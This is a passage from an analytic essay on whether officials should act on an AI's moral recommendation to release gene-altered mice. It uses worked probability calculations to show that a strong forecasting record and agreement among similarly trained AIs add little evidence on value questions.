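The AI's record supports its forecasts about whether the genetic change would spread, how many mice would die young, and what would happen to the owls that eat them. But it is no direct evidence about whether a short and painful life is worse than no life at all. The theorems about track records show that good scores do not prove knowledge, even on the questions that were scored.

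Suppose the policy is worth 100 if the argument is right and −1,000 if it is wrong, since the loss would be permanent. Acting is then better than doing nothing only if the chance that the argument is right exceeds 1,000/1,100, or about 91%. The AI puts that chance at 99%. If officials think there is an 80% chance that the AI's reliability extends to moral questions, and that otherwise its conclusion is as likely to be wrong as right, their own estimate should be 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 89.2%, and they shouldn't release the mice. The decision depends on the 80% estimate, which another thousand accurate forecasts would barely change.

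The officials could instead wait ten years and act then if nobody has found a fault. Suppose the delay reduces the benefit from 100 to 90, and nobody wrongly rejects a sound argument. Waiting is then better than never acting if ten years of research would have more than about a 26% chance of exposing an existing fault.

Dai's position implies that the officials should not release the mice, and should spend the ten years learning how philosophical reasoning works. Without that understanding, the delay might expose very few of the faults that people can't recognize. Bentham's Bulldog expects advanced AIs to make fast progress in philosophy, so he should be more hopeful about the delay. His approach would use it to build several AIs that reason differently and see whether they reach the same conclusion. On Williamson's view, many researchers should scrutinize the argument for a long time, as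 they would a surprising scientific result. Hardwig's argument would allow officials to defer to the AI if they had good reason to think it an expert on this question, but its expertise is in doubt.

None of these positions favors releasing the mice immediately because of the forecasting record. The calculation would be different on a small island where people could bring the mice back, because the loss if the argument is wrong might be no larger than the gain if it is right. A chance of just over 50% that the argument is right would then be enough, and the officials already have 89%. The trial would test the AI's claims about biology, but it would provide no new evidence about whether a mouse's life is worth living.

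### What agreement among AI systems adds

Officials might ask four more AIs about the mice. Suppose each of the five answers 80% of such questions correctly, and the officials initially think either answer is equally likely. If the systems' errors are independent and all five agree, the odds that they are right are 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1.

Now suppose that on half of such questions, all five systems repeat the view that dominated their common training text, and that this view is right 80% of the time. On the other half they judge independently. All five will then be right on 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8⁵, or 56.4%, of all questions, and all five will be wrong on 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2⁵, or 10%. When they agree, the chance that they are right is 56.4/66.4, or about 85%, only five points higher than for one system. Goldman made the same point about people, arguing that if a guru's followers believe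 whatever he says, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his word.

Bowkis and colleagues describe ten AI-written papers that all conclude that a new AI is safe. If the papers share an assumption that nobody has noticed, someone who treats them as ten separate pieces of evidence will be far too confident. Their paper lists several sources of shared error, including training data, reward models and the AIs' weights. They argue that this could happen, but they don't measure how strongly the errors of real AI systems are related.

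Bentham's Bulldog would still trust conclusions that very different AIs converge on. A commenter on Dai's 2019 post similarly proposed building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and gaining confidence in them if they kept agreeing with one another and with careful human reasoning. Dai replied that this could easily miss errors nobody knew to test for, including errors involving whole classes of philosophical problems that people haven't yet discovered.

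Giving the five AIs different epistemic constitutions would help if the likely mistake is in how they weigh reasons. It would help much less if the mistake comes from what they all read. For instance, they might share a view of animal suffering that most writers in their training text took for granted. Disagreement among the AIs could be more useful to the officials than agreement. If the AI that prefers simple theories recommends releasing the mice and the one that relies on intuitions about particular cases doesn't, the officials will know that the recommendation depends on how much weight such intuitions deserve, which an excellent forecasting record doesn't settle.
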